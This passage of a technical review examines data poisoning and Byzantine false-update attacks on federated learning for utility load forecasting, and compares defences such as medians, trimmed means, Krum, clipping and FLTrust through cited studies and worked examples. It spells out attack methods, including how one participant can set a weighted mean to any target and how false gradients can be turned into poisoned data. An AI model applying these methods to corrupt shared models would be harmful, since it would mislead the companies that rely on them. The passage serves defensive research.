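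A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 1, and each local pass takes a participant 10% of the remaining way there. Let $a$ be the fraction of the distance covered in one round, which is 0.10 for one pass and 0.65 for ten. From a shared value $w$, every participant reaches $v = w + a(1-w)$. Nine return $v$ and the attacker returns $-v$, so the new shared value is $0.9v - 0.1v = 0.8v$. Once this stops changing from round to round,

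$$v = \frac{a}{0.2 + 0.8a}$$

With one pass per round, the honest participants' own models settle at 0.36, an error of 64%. With ten passes, they settle at 0.90, an error of 10%. The formula does not include the number of rounds. After a few dozen rounds, the effects of the attacker and the honest participants balance, and another 900 rounds of attack do no further harm.

The remaining error of 4.3% is still three times the clean error. More importantly, the remedy works less well for contaminated data. A participant with bad records would also make ten passes over them and return a model that fits the errors more closely. In the earlier example of ten utilities, where one has a fault that doubles its readings, the shared value stays at 1.1 no matter how many passes they all make. Only the other nine utilities' own copies improve, because each has just trained on clean data. Longer local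 training therefore protects a company that uses its own copy of the model, but does little for a company that relies on the shared model, such as a new one without data.

### Federations without a server

Participants can also pass models directly to each other, without a server. Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting*, tested whether this limits the effect of poisoned data. They used three hourly load series from PJM, an American grid operator, and divided each among ten participants. They poisoned the first participant's data by mirroring the daily load curve, which turns rises into falls but hardly changes the overall statistics. Training took 30 rounds with five local passes each.

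With a server, the clean shared model had an error of 2.71%. Poisoning only one participant in ten raised the error to 10.2%, 15.3% and 8.6% on the three series. That is three to six times the clean figure, and much more than dilution would suggest. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because the test set combines a tenth of every participant's data and the attacker in this scenario can reach test data as well as training data. If the test set includes mirrored readings, even a perfect forecast would score badly on them.

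Shabbir and colleagues compared this arrangement with three that have no server. In a "line", each participant passes its model to the next. In a "ring", the last participant also passes its model to the first. In a "bus", each participant sends its model to everyone further down the line. The table shows the poisoned participant's own error.

| Load series | With a server | Line | Ring | Bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
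| APE | 6.07% | 3.48% | 0.48% | 0.70% |
| PJME | 18.49% | 5.27% | 4.29% | 5.70% |
| COMED | 10.19% | 4.88% | 4.55% | 3.98% |

The paper's abstract gives the server-free errors as 0.48%, 4.29% and 0.702%. The 0.702% figure matches none of the COMED results and seems to be the bus result for APE.

The errors of the other nine participants are a better test of protection than the poisoned participant's, because they show how far the contamination spreads. Many of the nine already had low errors with a server, such as 2.5%, 1.3% and 1.1% for three honest participants on the PJME series. On COMED, the second participant's error fell from 3.95% with a server to 1.31% in a line and 2.65% in a ring. This improvement is real but smaller than the headline one. There is also no clean server-free run to compare with. The poisoned participant's 0.48% is far below the clean shared model's 2.71%, and since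 poisoning would hardly improve a forecast, the two figures must measure different things.

The order of training may explain part of the advantage. In a line, the participants train one after another, and the poisoned one was first. If each continues from the model it receives, the nine honest participants that follow can undo the poisoned one's influence, much as local retraining does. A fair test would vary the poisoned participant's position, because no honest participant would train after it if it were last.

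*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2024) also reports that training without a server is strongly robust to poisoning, in a network whose connections switch at random. The two PJM studies, the comparison of server-free federations and the study of local passes, are not fully independent, because Manzoor co-wrote both and both use the COMED series. His doctoral thesis, *Securing Intelligent Networks* (2025), presents server-free training as one of his defences. Another group would need to repeat the results on data from separate companies, because ten slices of one regional load series resemble each other far more than load data from ten utilities do.

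### When each party measures something different

In all these experiments, the participants hold the same kind of record about different customers or periods. Grid operators can also use vertical federated learning, in which each party holds different measurements of the same events. Tucker, Hossain and Singh (2024) tested this at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory in *Performance Evaluation of Vertical Federated Machine Learning Against Adversarial Threats*. They simulated a small distribution grid with three areas, each with a battery whose power output responds to the local voltage. The model's task was to detect tampering with the signals that control this response.

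Each area's part of the model condenses its own measurements into six numbers and sends them to the control centre. The control centre averages the three sets and uses a separately trained model to determine each of three things: whether an attack is under way, which area it affects and what kind it is. Tucker and colleagues then interfered with one area's numbers by blocking them, replacing them with genuine numbers from another time, or replacing them with the largest values the area had ever sent. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the three areas.

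| Question | No interference | Numbers blocked | Old numbers | Largest values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there an attack? | 98.8% | 95.4% | 79.3% | 50.0% |
| Which area? | 95.8% | 87.1% | 69.1% | 36.3% |
| What kind? | 70.6% | 50.6% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

Tucker and colleagues' other scores for this case imply that the detector reached 50% by classifying every sample as an attack, which would have given operators a permanent alarm. Taking the largest of the three areas' values instead of the average did not help the detector tell attacks from normal operation. It raised accuracy in locating the attack from 36% to 48%, but when an area's values were missing it scored 66%, compared with 87% for averaging.

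False numbers did more harm than missing ones on all three questions. A control centre that could identify and ignore the bad area would answer the yes-or-no question correctly about 95% of the time. But ignoring an area loses more information here than in an ordinary federation, because the other two areas do not hold its measurements. When two areas sent nothing, accuracy on the location question fell to 59%.

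Tucker and colleagues interfered only after training had finished. This is evasion in the terms used earlier, so the experiment does not show how faulty records would affect training. It does show that the dilution argument relies on participants being roughly interchangeable. If one area supplies a third of the evidence about every event, adding more customers' records to the federation does not by itself make that area's share negligible.

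### Comparisons with pooled training

In *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025) compared federated with centralised learning under attack. They trained models to recognise abnormal days in hourly smart-meter readings, with each house as a participant. They report that the attacks affected federated learning more than centralised learning, and that even weak versions of one attack reduced the federated model's accuracy by more than 10%.

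Both attacks use the model's gradients to find which direction to move each reading to increase the error. The simpler attack, FGSM, moves the readings once, while PGD repeats the calculation and moves them several times. Telila and colleagues attribute PGD's greater effect to this repetition. But PGD normally limits the total change, and their formula does not, so ten steps could move a reading ten times as far as one step of the same size. Some of the difference between the attacks may therefore be due to larger changes in the data.

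Telila and colleagues also used artificial anomalies. They treated all recorded days as normal and created abnormal ones by setting consumption to zero for an hour or two, or by raising or lowering it by 50% to 150%. Lowering consumption by more than 100% makes it negative, which a simple rule would catch in a home without solar panels. The accuracy figures may therefore not hold for real faults or theft.

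As shown earlier, federated and centralised learning give identical models if they use the same records and weights and each participant takes one local step per round. Any extra damage in the federation must therefore come from a departure from those conditions. Telila and colleagues' participants train for several passes per round, and the server gives them equal weight. The contamination may also differ. In the federated version, a malicious house uses the model's gradients to alter its data when it takes part in a round, so the attack can adapt as the model changes. A company that trains on a pooled archive would more often face records falsified once, before training. A federation could therefore do worse because participants have continuing access to the model, even if keeping the data separate made no difference to the effect of fixed errors.

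Mostafanezhad and Mohammadi also include centralised training in their comparison. They propose a load forecaster that tailors the model to each participant and uses a distance-based defence against poisoning, and they report a 16% improvement at a 16% higher cost. The improvement is for both features combined, so it does not show how much comes from resisting contamination rather than from tailoring.

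Telila and colleagues therefore provide the only direct evidence from energy data among these experiments, and it supports pooled training, at least against an attacker who can follow the model as it learns. The digit experiment by Sabella and colleagues remains the clearest comparison in which both methods used the same contaminated records, and its result depended on whether one participant held all of those records or many participants held some. Repeating that comparison on utility data would need little new work. With the 20 Australian homes, for example, researchers could combine each pair's records, including the poisoned half, train one model on them, and compare its error with the federation's load errors of 0.139 and 0.169.

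## Is contaminated data less dangerous than a participant that sends false updates?

A utility with faulty meters still follows the training procedure and computes its update from its records, which limits the damage to what bad records can cause. An intruder who takes over the utility's training computer can ignore the records and send any numbers. Arbitrary updates can also occur without an intruder. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, give stalled processes as one possible cause. A software bug that garbles the model's parameters would have the same effect.

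The load forecasting experiments cannot show how much more harm false updates do than bad data, because the studies of each used different attacks and different numbers of rounds.

### What a range check can limit

In the earlier example of ten equally weighted utilities, nine have a true value of 1.0, and all ten train until they reach their own values. If they all discard readings above 2.0, the tenth utility's remaining records cannot average more than 2.0, so the shared value cannot exceed 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1. If the tenth utility instead sends a false update of 6.0, the shared value becomes 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 1.5. The range check does not prevent this because it only screens readings.

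A larger federation does not help against false updates either, because a participant that can choose its update freely can make it large enough to offset the added participants. Among a hundred utilities, bad readings from one could move the shared value only to 1.01, but a false update of 51 would still move it to 1.5.

Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every linear combining rule, meaning any rule that multiplies each update $V_i$ by a fixed non-zero weight $\lambda_i$ and adds up the results. If participant $n$ wants the outcome to be $U$, it sends

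$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

With weights of 0.1 and a target of 1.5, this gives (1.5 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 6.0. A single Byzantine participant can therefore choose the result, whether the server weights participants equally or by their number of records. The proof assumes that this participant knows what the others are sending, but the participant can often estimate this from how the shared model last changed. The server could set the bad participant's weight to zero if it knew which one was bad. Otherwise it needs a nonlinear rule, such as a median.

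An update of 6.0 is easy to spot when the model is a load and loads never exceed 2.0, but most parameters are not readings. In the earlier toy model, the parameter was the extra kilowatts a household draws for each degree of cold, with honest values between 0.10 and 0.20. On an evening 0.1 degrees colder than the reference temperature, a household's record might show 2 kW of extra load. Each figure is plausible alone, but together they imply 20 kW per degree. A dataset full of such records would pass a range check on every column and still produce an update at least a hundred times too large. Whether bad data are safer than false updates therefore depends on the model and on which combinations of values the checks cover.

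### How a dataset can reproduce a false update

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that in one family of methods, bad data can do everything that false updates can. The family is personalised federated learning, in which each participant keeps a model of its own, $\theta_n$, alongside the shared model $\rho$. Training looks for the models that minimise

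$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

The first sum totals each model's error on its owner's data $D_n$. The second penalises models for differing from the shared model. A larger $\lambda$ brings the method closer to ordinary federated learning with a single model.

Suppose a participant can steer the shared model to some target by sending false gradients. The theorem states that it can also get the shared model as close to that target as it likes by choosing its data and then following the procedure. The proof requires several conditions:

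- Each participant's error function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.
- The step size is constant, and the false gradients settle down to a fixed value.
- The penalty is the squared distance above or one of two variants that grow more slowly.
- A participant with enough honest data ends up with roughly the model that generated those data, whatever the others do.

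The last condition is the learning guarantee. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that linear and logistic regression satisfy it.

The proof converts the false gradient into a model, and then the model into data. In this method, the gradient a participant sends depends only on how far its own model is from the shared one. So for any permitted false gradient, there is a model that would lead an honest participant to send that gradient or a close approximation of it. The attacker finds this model and uses it to label a large number of inputs. Training on these labelled inputs recovers the model, because the learning guarantee that stops honest participants from being overruled also applies to the attacker's data.

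In the ten-utility example, a false update of 6.0 is equivalent to a dataset in which every reading is 6.0. The range check would reject that dataset, but the theorem includes no checks on the data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a practical version of the attack on handwritten digits. Ten honest participants held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker estimated the others' combined gradient from the last change in the shared model, found a false gradient that would counteract it, and converted this into images. About 2,000 of these images were enough to relabel the digits completely, although the honest participants held 60,000. Some had pixel values outside the valid range, so a simple check would have caught them. A version that stayed within the range worked equally well but needed considerably more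 images.

In linear regression, the attacker similarly needs more records to make the bad data less conspicuous. One record can set the shared model to any target, but its inputs must grow in proportion to the number of participants, and its label with the square of that number. If the attacker uses inputs of normal size, the number of records needed grows with the square of the number of participants. Limiting each customer or company to a plausible number of records would therefore help, in addition to a range check.

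Changing the penalty was a more direct defence. If the penalty grows with the distance to the shared model instead of the squared distance, each participant's influence on that model is limited. With this change, the false-gradient attack on the digits failed. The two kinds of attack are still equivalent under this penalty, but both are weaker.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also argue that poisoned data are harder to detect than false gradients, since the attacker can hand over its dataset and prove that it followed the procedure. They are thinking of applications such as content moderation, where nobody can show that an opinion is false. But an engineer can test a meter and compare its readings with those of the transformer that supplies it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues likewise contrast data that internet users generate with data from owned, audited and trustworthy sensors. Many utility sensors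 fit that description, but a meter in the home of a customer who steals electricity does not.

### Neural networks are harder to steer with data

The equivalence theorem does not cover whole neural networks. Their error functions are not convex. The learning guarantee also fails, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so no single set of parameters is correct. Farhadkhani and colleagues say their theory still essentially applies if only the last layer is trained.

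Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether contaminated data and false updates do similar damage to whole networks. They trained image classifiers on ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. At each training step, the attacker computed a harmful gradient, then searched for images that would produce a similar one. Such images may not exist, because a small colour picture has only 3,072 adjustable values and a network has many more parameters.

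With ordinary gradient descent and plain averaging, false gradients reduced accuracy to about 10% even when they made up only 1% of contributions. Poisoned images could do this too, but less reliably. At 1%, the strongest of the three poisoning attacks made training collapse in three runs out of four, while the other two at most slowed it slightly. The difference was much larger with Adam, a widely used training method that rescales each step. False gradients again reduced accuracy to 10%, but poisoned images left it just above 66% at 1% and above 61% at 20%, compared with 67.1% for clean training.

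The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues restricted the images it could use. It worked best with arbitrary pixel values, less well with valid images, and worst when each poisoned image had to stay close to a real one. Plausibility checks on utility data might similarly weaken an attack, although nobody has shown this for load or leakage models.

The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current parameters and could recalculate the poisoned images at every step. A federated participant can have this kind of access, as in the experiment by Telila and colleagues, but a company that supplies records to a pooled archive normally does not.

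### Training error grows at the same rate

The results so far mostly concern plain averaging. Once the server uses a robust rule, the question becomes whether the remaining damage is smaller when participants can only corrupt their data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, show that for training error, the damage is of the same order. If $f$ of $n$ participants are bad, and $f$ is less than half of $n$, the excess error on the honest participants' data is of order

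$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ, and $\mu$ relates to how steeply the error rises away from the best model. When participants poison their data, no method that trains on gradients can guarantee a lower error than this. A method that discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging achieves an error of the same order, even against Byzantine participants. The proof covers smooth error functions that satisfy a condition somewhat weaker than strong convexity.

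The ten utilities show why this limit can be reached without false updates. Nine report 1.0 and one reports 2.0, and the server has no information beyond these numbers except that at most one utility is faulty. If the utility at 2.0 is faulty, the right answer is 1.0. But that utility may be an honest company in a hot city, while one of those at 1.0 is faulty. The right answer is then the mean of the nine honest values, (8 × 1.0 + 2.0) / 9 = 1.11. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its answer will be wrong by at least 0.055 in one of them. Ordinary bad readings are enough to create this uncertainty, which is greater when honest utilities differ more.

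Two kinds of damage "of the same order" can still differ in size. With 2 bad participants out of 20, the constants in the paper's proofs give a lower limit of about 0.03 × $\zeta^2/\mu$ on the worst-case damage from poisoned data and an upper limit of about 3.8 × $\zeta^2/\mu$ on the worst-case damage from Byzantine participants. The true worst cases could be nearly equal or differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The result shows that both kinds of damage grow in the same way as $f/n$ increases, but not how much worse false updates are for a federation of 20 utilities.

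Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider bad records spread across all participants. If $b$ of each participant's $m$ records are bad, the added error is of order $(b/m)\,\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients vary among one participant's own records. So when participants differ greatly from one another, it is worse for a tenth of them to have entirely bad data than for all of them to have a tenth of their records bad.

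Sabella and colleagues found the opposite in their digit experiment, where spreading the altered images did far more harm. But their participants did not filter their own records, and most had no genuine nines left. In the theorem's method, every participant discards extreme gradients from its own records before sending anything. When metering faults are spread across every utility, cleaning the data locally therefore matters as much as the server's rule.

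### Error on new data can grow faster

A forecaster has to be accurate on days outside its training data, so low training error is not enough. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study the gap between error on training records and error on new ones. Earlier experiments had repeatedly found lower test accuracy under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning. Nobody knew whether the difference was inherent or whether researchers had used weak poisoning attacks.

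Their proofs use a property called stability. A training method is stable to within $\varepsilon$ if replacing any one honest training record changes the model's expected error on any record by at most $\varepsilon$. This limits the gap because, if one training record is replaced with a new one from the same source, the resulting model was not trained on the original record, yet its expected error on that record differs by at most $\varepsilon$. The same is true for every training record, so on average the error on training records and on new records can differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

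Filtering can make a method less stable. Boudou and colleagues analyse a rule that averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best and discards the others. Suppose three utilities with 100 records each, at most one of which is bad, send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99. The rule averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, to get 0.495. If a change to one record at the first utility moves that utility's gradient from 0 to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the result jumps to −0.505. A plain mean would have moved by only 0.003.

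A bad participant can create such near-ties by choosing its data, but the harm is limited. Changing one honest record can replace at most $f$ of the $n-f$ updates that the rule keeps, and every update is still the gradient of a real or invented record. Boudou and colleagues prove that the loss of stability is then of order $f/(n-f)$.

Byzantine participants can send updates outside the range of gradients that records can produce. Suppose 8 of 20 participants are bad, and the largest gradient any record can produce is 1 in either direction. Six honest participants send 1 and the other six send −1, so the honest mean is 0. If the eight bad participants all send about 2.06, the twelve updates that agree best are theirs and the honest ones at 1, of which four are included. These twelve average 1.71, which no dataset could have produced. Byzantine participants can also watch the honest updates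 and react when a single record changes, whereas the poisoning analysis assumes that participants fix their data before training.

With these two freedoms, the loss of stability is at least of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when $f$ is at least a third of $n$. For 20 participants, with constants omitted, the two expressions give:

| Bad participants out of 20 | Data poisoning, $f/(n-f)$ | Byzantine, $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ |
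| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 2.12 |

These figures show that the disadvantage of facing Byzantine participants grows as the bad participants approach half of the federation, but they don't measure forecast error. Boudou and colleagues also construct a case in which the gap between training error and error on new data is proportional to the loss of stability, so the difference can affect how well the model performs on new data.

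When fewer than a third of participants are bad, nobody has proved that the harm from Byzantine participants and from data poisoning differs by more than a constant factor. The best lower limit for Byzantine participants is of order $f/(n-2f)$, which is within a constant factor of the limit for data poisoning. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that this is the true rate for the method they study. The reason is that with fewer bad participants, the updates the rule keeps must include honest ones from both sides, so bad updates have to stay closer to the rest to avoid being discarded. In a simulation with 15 participants, Byzantine behaviour did clearly more harm than worst-case poisoning for every number of bad participants from one to seven. The simulation used data built to be as vulnerable as possible, with one record per participant, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be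 for meter readings.

To control at least a third of a federation of ten utilities, an attacker would have to take over four companies. Shared faults can reach that level more easily, as with the third of Watercare's meters that came from one manufacturer, but they would usually cause bad data rather than false updates. A bug or an intrusion in shared training software is the most plausible way for that many participants to become Byzantine.

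### Why the results do not conflict

The equivalence theorem concerns whether one participant can steer the shared model to a target when it can use any data and the server sums every gradient. Boudou and colleagues analyse a server that filters updates and participants that cannot change their data during training. They also measure the part of the error that depends on stability, which is how strongly the model reacts to one record, and the limits on what poisoned data can do make a difference there. Training error depends instead on how far each combined step is from the honest direction, and poisoned data can already push that step off course to the same order as false updates.

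The 2024 result on training error also assumes that honest participants draw new records at every step. Boudou and colleagues note that the two kinds of attack then lead to comparable error on new data too. They instead analyse participants that train repeatedly on a fixed dataset, which is closer to a utility training on its archive. Their analysis allows only one local step per round, and they expect but do not prove that the conclusion holds for several.

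Cryptography could in principle remove the difference by forcing participants to follow the procedure. With a zero-knowledge proof, a participant can show, without revealing its data, that its readings lie within a permitted range and that it computed its update correctly from a dataset it had committed to beforehand. In the ten-utility example, the server would reject the false update of 6.0, and the shared value could again reach at most 1.1. A utility with faulty meters would still pass, because it computed its update correctly from the readings it had. Boudou and colleagues recommend such proofs but did not implement them.

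## Can the server filter out contaminated contributions?

A single participant can move a weighted mean to any value, so the server must combine updates in some other way to protect the model. It cannot see the participants' records, so it can compare an update only with those of other participants or with one it computes from trusted data. Most robust aggregation rules, which limit the effect of a minority of bad updates, compare participants with each other. They therefore rely on most participants being sound and on sound participants resembling one another.

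### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest remedy is to replace the mean with a statistic that extreme values barely affect. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes one model parameter at a time, sorts the values that participants sent for it, and keeps the middle one (or the average of the middle two). For the trimmed mean, it removes the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With $n$ participants, if $U_k$ is the set of values left for parameter $k$, the result is

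$$g_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

In the earlier example of ten equally weighted utilities, nine have a value of 1.0 and one has 2.0. The median is 1.0. Removing the highest and lowest values leaves eight values of 1.0, so the trimmed mean is also 1.0. If the tenth utility instead sends a false update of 6.0, or even six million, neither result changes.

Sound utilities never agree exactly, so bad ones can still shift the median. Suppose seven sound utilities send values of 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and so on up to 1.15, and three bad ones send enormous numbers. The median of all ten is 1.075, while the median of the sound seven is 1.00. As long as the bad utilities are fewer than half, they cannot push the median outside the range of sound values. The trimmed mean also stays within that range if the server removes at least as many values from each end as there are bad utilities. Unlike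 the median, it therefore requires an estimate of how many there are.

Yin and colleagues work out how much error remains. If $f$ of the $n$ participants are bad and each participant has $m$ records, the trimmed mean's error is of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of parameters. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from $nm$ records. The first is the bad participants' share multiplied by the typical error of one participant's own estimate. For error functions that curve upwards everywhere, no rule can achieve a better rate. The median has an extra term of order $1/m$, which is negligible for companies with long archives but can matter for new meters. With 10,000 meters, 1% of them bad, and 1,000 readings each (three weeks of half-hourly data), both terms in the formula are about 0.0003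 and the median's extra term is 0.001.

More records help because honest participants then agree more closely, which makes bad contributions easier to detect. But this requires all honest records to come from the same distribution, and more data will not make cooling demand in Orlando match that in Ottawa. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) objects to Byzantine-tolerant rules in general because they assume identically distributed data, an assumption that is false for federated learning.

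The number of parameters also matters, because a bad participant can shift every parameter by an amount too small to stand out, and the shifts add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares rules under the assumption that the gradients have bounded covariance, which is weaker than the assumption Yin and colleagues make. Under this weaker assumption, the worst-case error of a median or trimmed mean that treats each parameter separately is $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a small network with 66,565 parameters, that factor is 258.

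Yin and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits, which they divided at random into equal shares. In the first two tests, they replaced each label $y$ on the bad machines with $9-y$, so a 0 became a 9. In the third, the bad machine had random labels, and the server combined the models only once, after each machine had finished training. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Test | Clean, mean | Contaminated, mean | Contaminated, median | Contaminated, trimmed mean |
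| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 bad | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Neural network, 1 of 10 bad | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one round, 1 of 10 bad | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | Not tested |

The rules recovered most of the lost accuracy under favourable conditions. Every honest machine had the same mixture of digits, and the bad machines followed the training procedure without trying to evade the filter. The one-round version might suit companies that would rather exchange models once than connect their systems for months, but its proof covers only quadratic error functions, as in linear regression.

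### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues instead judge each update as a whole. Their rule, Krum, assumes that at most $f$ of $n$ participants are Byzantine:

1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update $V_i$, it finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it, a set $N_i$, and adds up the distances to them.
3. It uses the update with the lowest total as the combined update, and discards all the others.

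The score in the second step is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Counting only the nearest updates prevents a simple form of collusion. Suppose eight utilities send 1.0, one sends 101 and another sends 12.1. A server that chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would pick 12.1, because that is the mean of all ten and the mean minimises this total. The 101 is sent only to make 12.1 look central. With $f=2$, Krum scores each update by its total squared distance to its six nearest neighbours. Each honest utility has seven others at 1.0, so its score is zero and the server picks 1.0.

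The guarantee holds if $2f+2<n$, which allows up to three Byzantine participants out of ten. It also requires the honest participants' gradients to be independent draws from one distribution and not too noisy. With three Byzantine participants out of ten, the proof requires the true gradient to be more than 9.1 times as long as the typical error in one participant's estimate of it. With one in ten, the factor is 4.8. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best fit, so this condition tends to fail late in training. Participants can reduce the noise by computing each gradient from more records, but halving it takes four times as many.

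*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly different version that works for any $f$ below half of $n$. It limits the squared error to at most

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the variance of the honest updates. For ten participants, $\kappa$ is 6.75 with one bad participant, 10.5 with three and 18 with four. Protection therefore weakens well before the bad participants reach half.

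Krum also wastes the updates it does not select, and Blanchard and colleagues discuss repeating the selection to use more of them. Krum does not always select an honest update. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* reports an experiment with ten participants in which Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds.

### Clipping

The server can also keep every update but shorten the long ones. In norm clipping, it sets a maximum length $\tau$ and replaces each update $u_i$ with

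$$u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

before averaging. An update here means the change from the shared model. In the ten-utility example with $\tau = 0.2$, the faulty utility can pull the shared value up by at most 0.2/10 = 0.02 per round. The other nine pull it back, and it settles at 1.02. A utility that sends 6.0 has the same effect.

The result in this example depends heavily on $\tau$. At 0.9 or above, clipping has no effect once training has settled, and the shared value stays at 1.1, as with a plain mean. At 0.05 the result is 1.006, but training is slow because the server also shortens the honest updates. Even at 0.2, training that starts from zero needs five rounds to reach 1.0. Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, criticise clipping for depending on this threshold.

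Centred clipping measures length from a reference point $v$, usually the combined update from the previous round, instead of from zero:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

Early in training, when all honest updates are long and point the same way, the server shortens only their departures from the common direction. It can repeat the calculation with $v_{\text{new}}$ as the reference. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) reports very stable accuracy for values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1,000 and for one to five repetitions. The objection about thresholds may therefore apply less to this version.

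That paper recommends combining centred clipping with momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging over several rounds partly cancels the random noise in honest updates but not a steady push from a bad participant, which makes the push easier to limit. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), applying a robust rule to such averages has become the leading approach. However, past errors linger. If each round keeps 90% of the old average, a utility that repairs its meters still sends about 35% of its old contaminated average ten rounds later, unless it resets the calculation.

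### Votes and groups

With sign-only updates, each participant reports only whether each parameter should go up or down, and the server follows the majority. If $g_i$ is participant $i$'s gradient and $\eta$ the step size, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\Big)$$

A false update, however large, counts as one vote per parameter. When the shared value is below 1.0, all ten utilities in the example vote to raise it. When it is above 1.0, nine vote to lower it, so it settles within one step of 1.0. A majority vote can in principle withstand up to half the participants being bad, but only if the honest participants agree on the direction. If the honest participants are split six to three, four bad votes are enough to reverse the result.

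Qureshi and colleagues defended their load forecasts with clustering, which groups updates by how similar their directions or values are. The server typically keeps the largest group. This method tolerates a minority of bad updates if the honest ones form one group and the bad ones fall outside it. If nine utilities send updates of 1.0 and one sends 2.0, clustering separates them easily, but it could also separate an honest coastal utility from nine inland ones.

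### When most participants share a fault

Now suppose a firmware fault makes six of the ten utilities read 1.2 while the other four still read the correct 1.0. The mean is 1.12, but the median is 1.2 because most of the utilities have the fault. Filtering with the median therefore increases the error from 0.12 to 0.20. The table compares the rules on this fault and on the two earlier cases.

| Rule | Bad participants tolerated out of ten | One utility at 2.0 | One false update of 6.0 | Six utilities at 1.2 |
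| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Median | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.125 |
| Trimmed mean, four from each end | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Krum, $f=3$ | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Clipping, $\tau=0.2$ | No sharp limit | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Majority vote on signs | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Largest group | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

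The rules that give the strongest protection against a minority do the most harm here because they treat the four correct utilities as outliers. Clipping at 0.2 makes no difference because all the values are within 0.2 of each other.

Unlike a median, clustering at least reveals the split. If the server reports both groups instead of silently deleting the smaller one, an engineer can check whether the six utilities bought the same meters.

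The limit also applies to each round separately. A federation of Watercare's meters, with up to two in five faulty, would stay below half overall. But if the server draws ten meters at random, six or more of them will be faulty in about 17% of rounds. A faulty majority occurs in about 2% of rounds with a hundred meters and almost never with a thousand.

### Checking updates against trusted data

A server with some reliable data of its own does not have to trust the majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give it a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset. Each round, the server trains on this dataset just as a participant would, producing an update $g_0$. It then handles each participant's update $g_i$ as follows:

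1. It computes the cosine $c_i$ of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, which is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.
2. It gives the participant a trust score $T_i = \max(0, c_i)$, so an update more than 90 degrees away counts for nothing.
3. It stretches or shrinks $g_i$ to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the results, weighted by trust score.

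$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\,g_i$$

If the trusted data read 1.0, this method gives 1.0 in all three cases in the table, including the firmware fault. However, the example makes the method look better than it is, because with only one parameter, every update it keeps becomes identical to the server's own and the participants contribute nothing. In a model with many parameters, their updates point in different directions and add information that the small dataset lacks.

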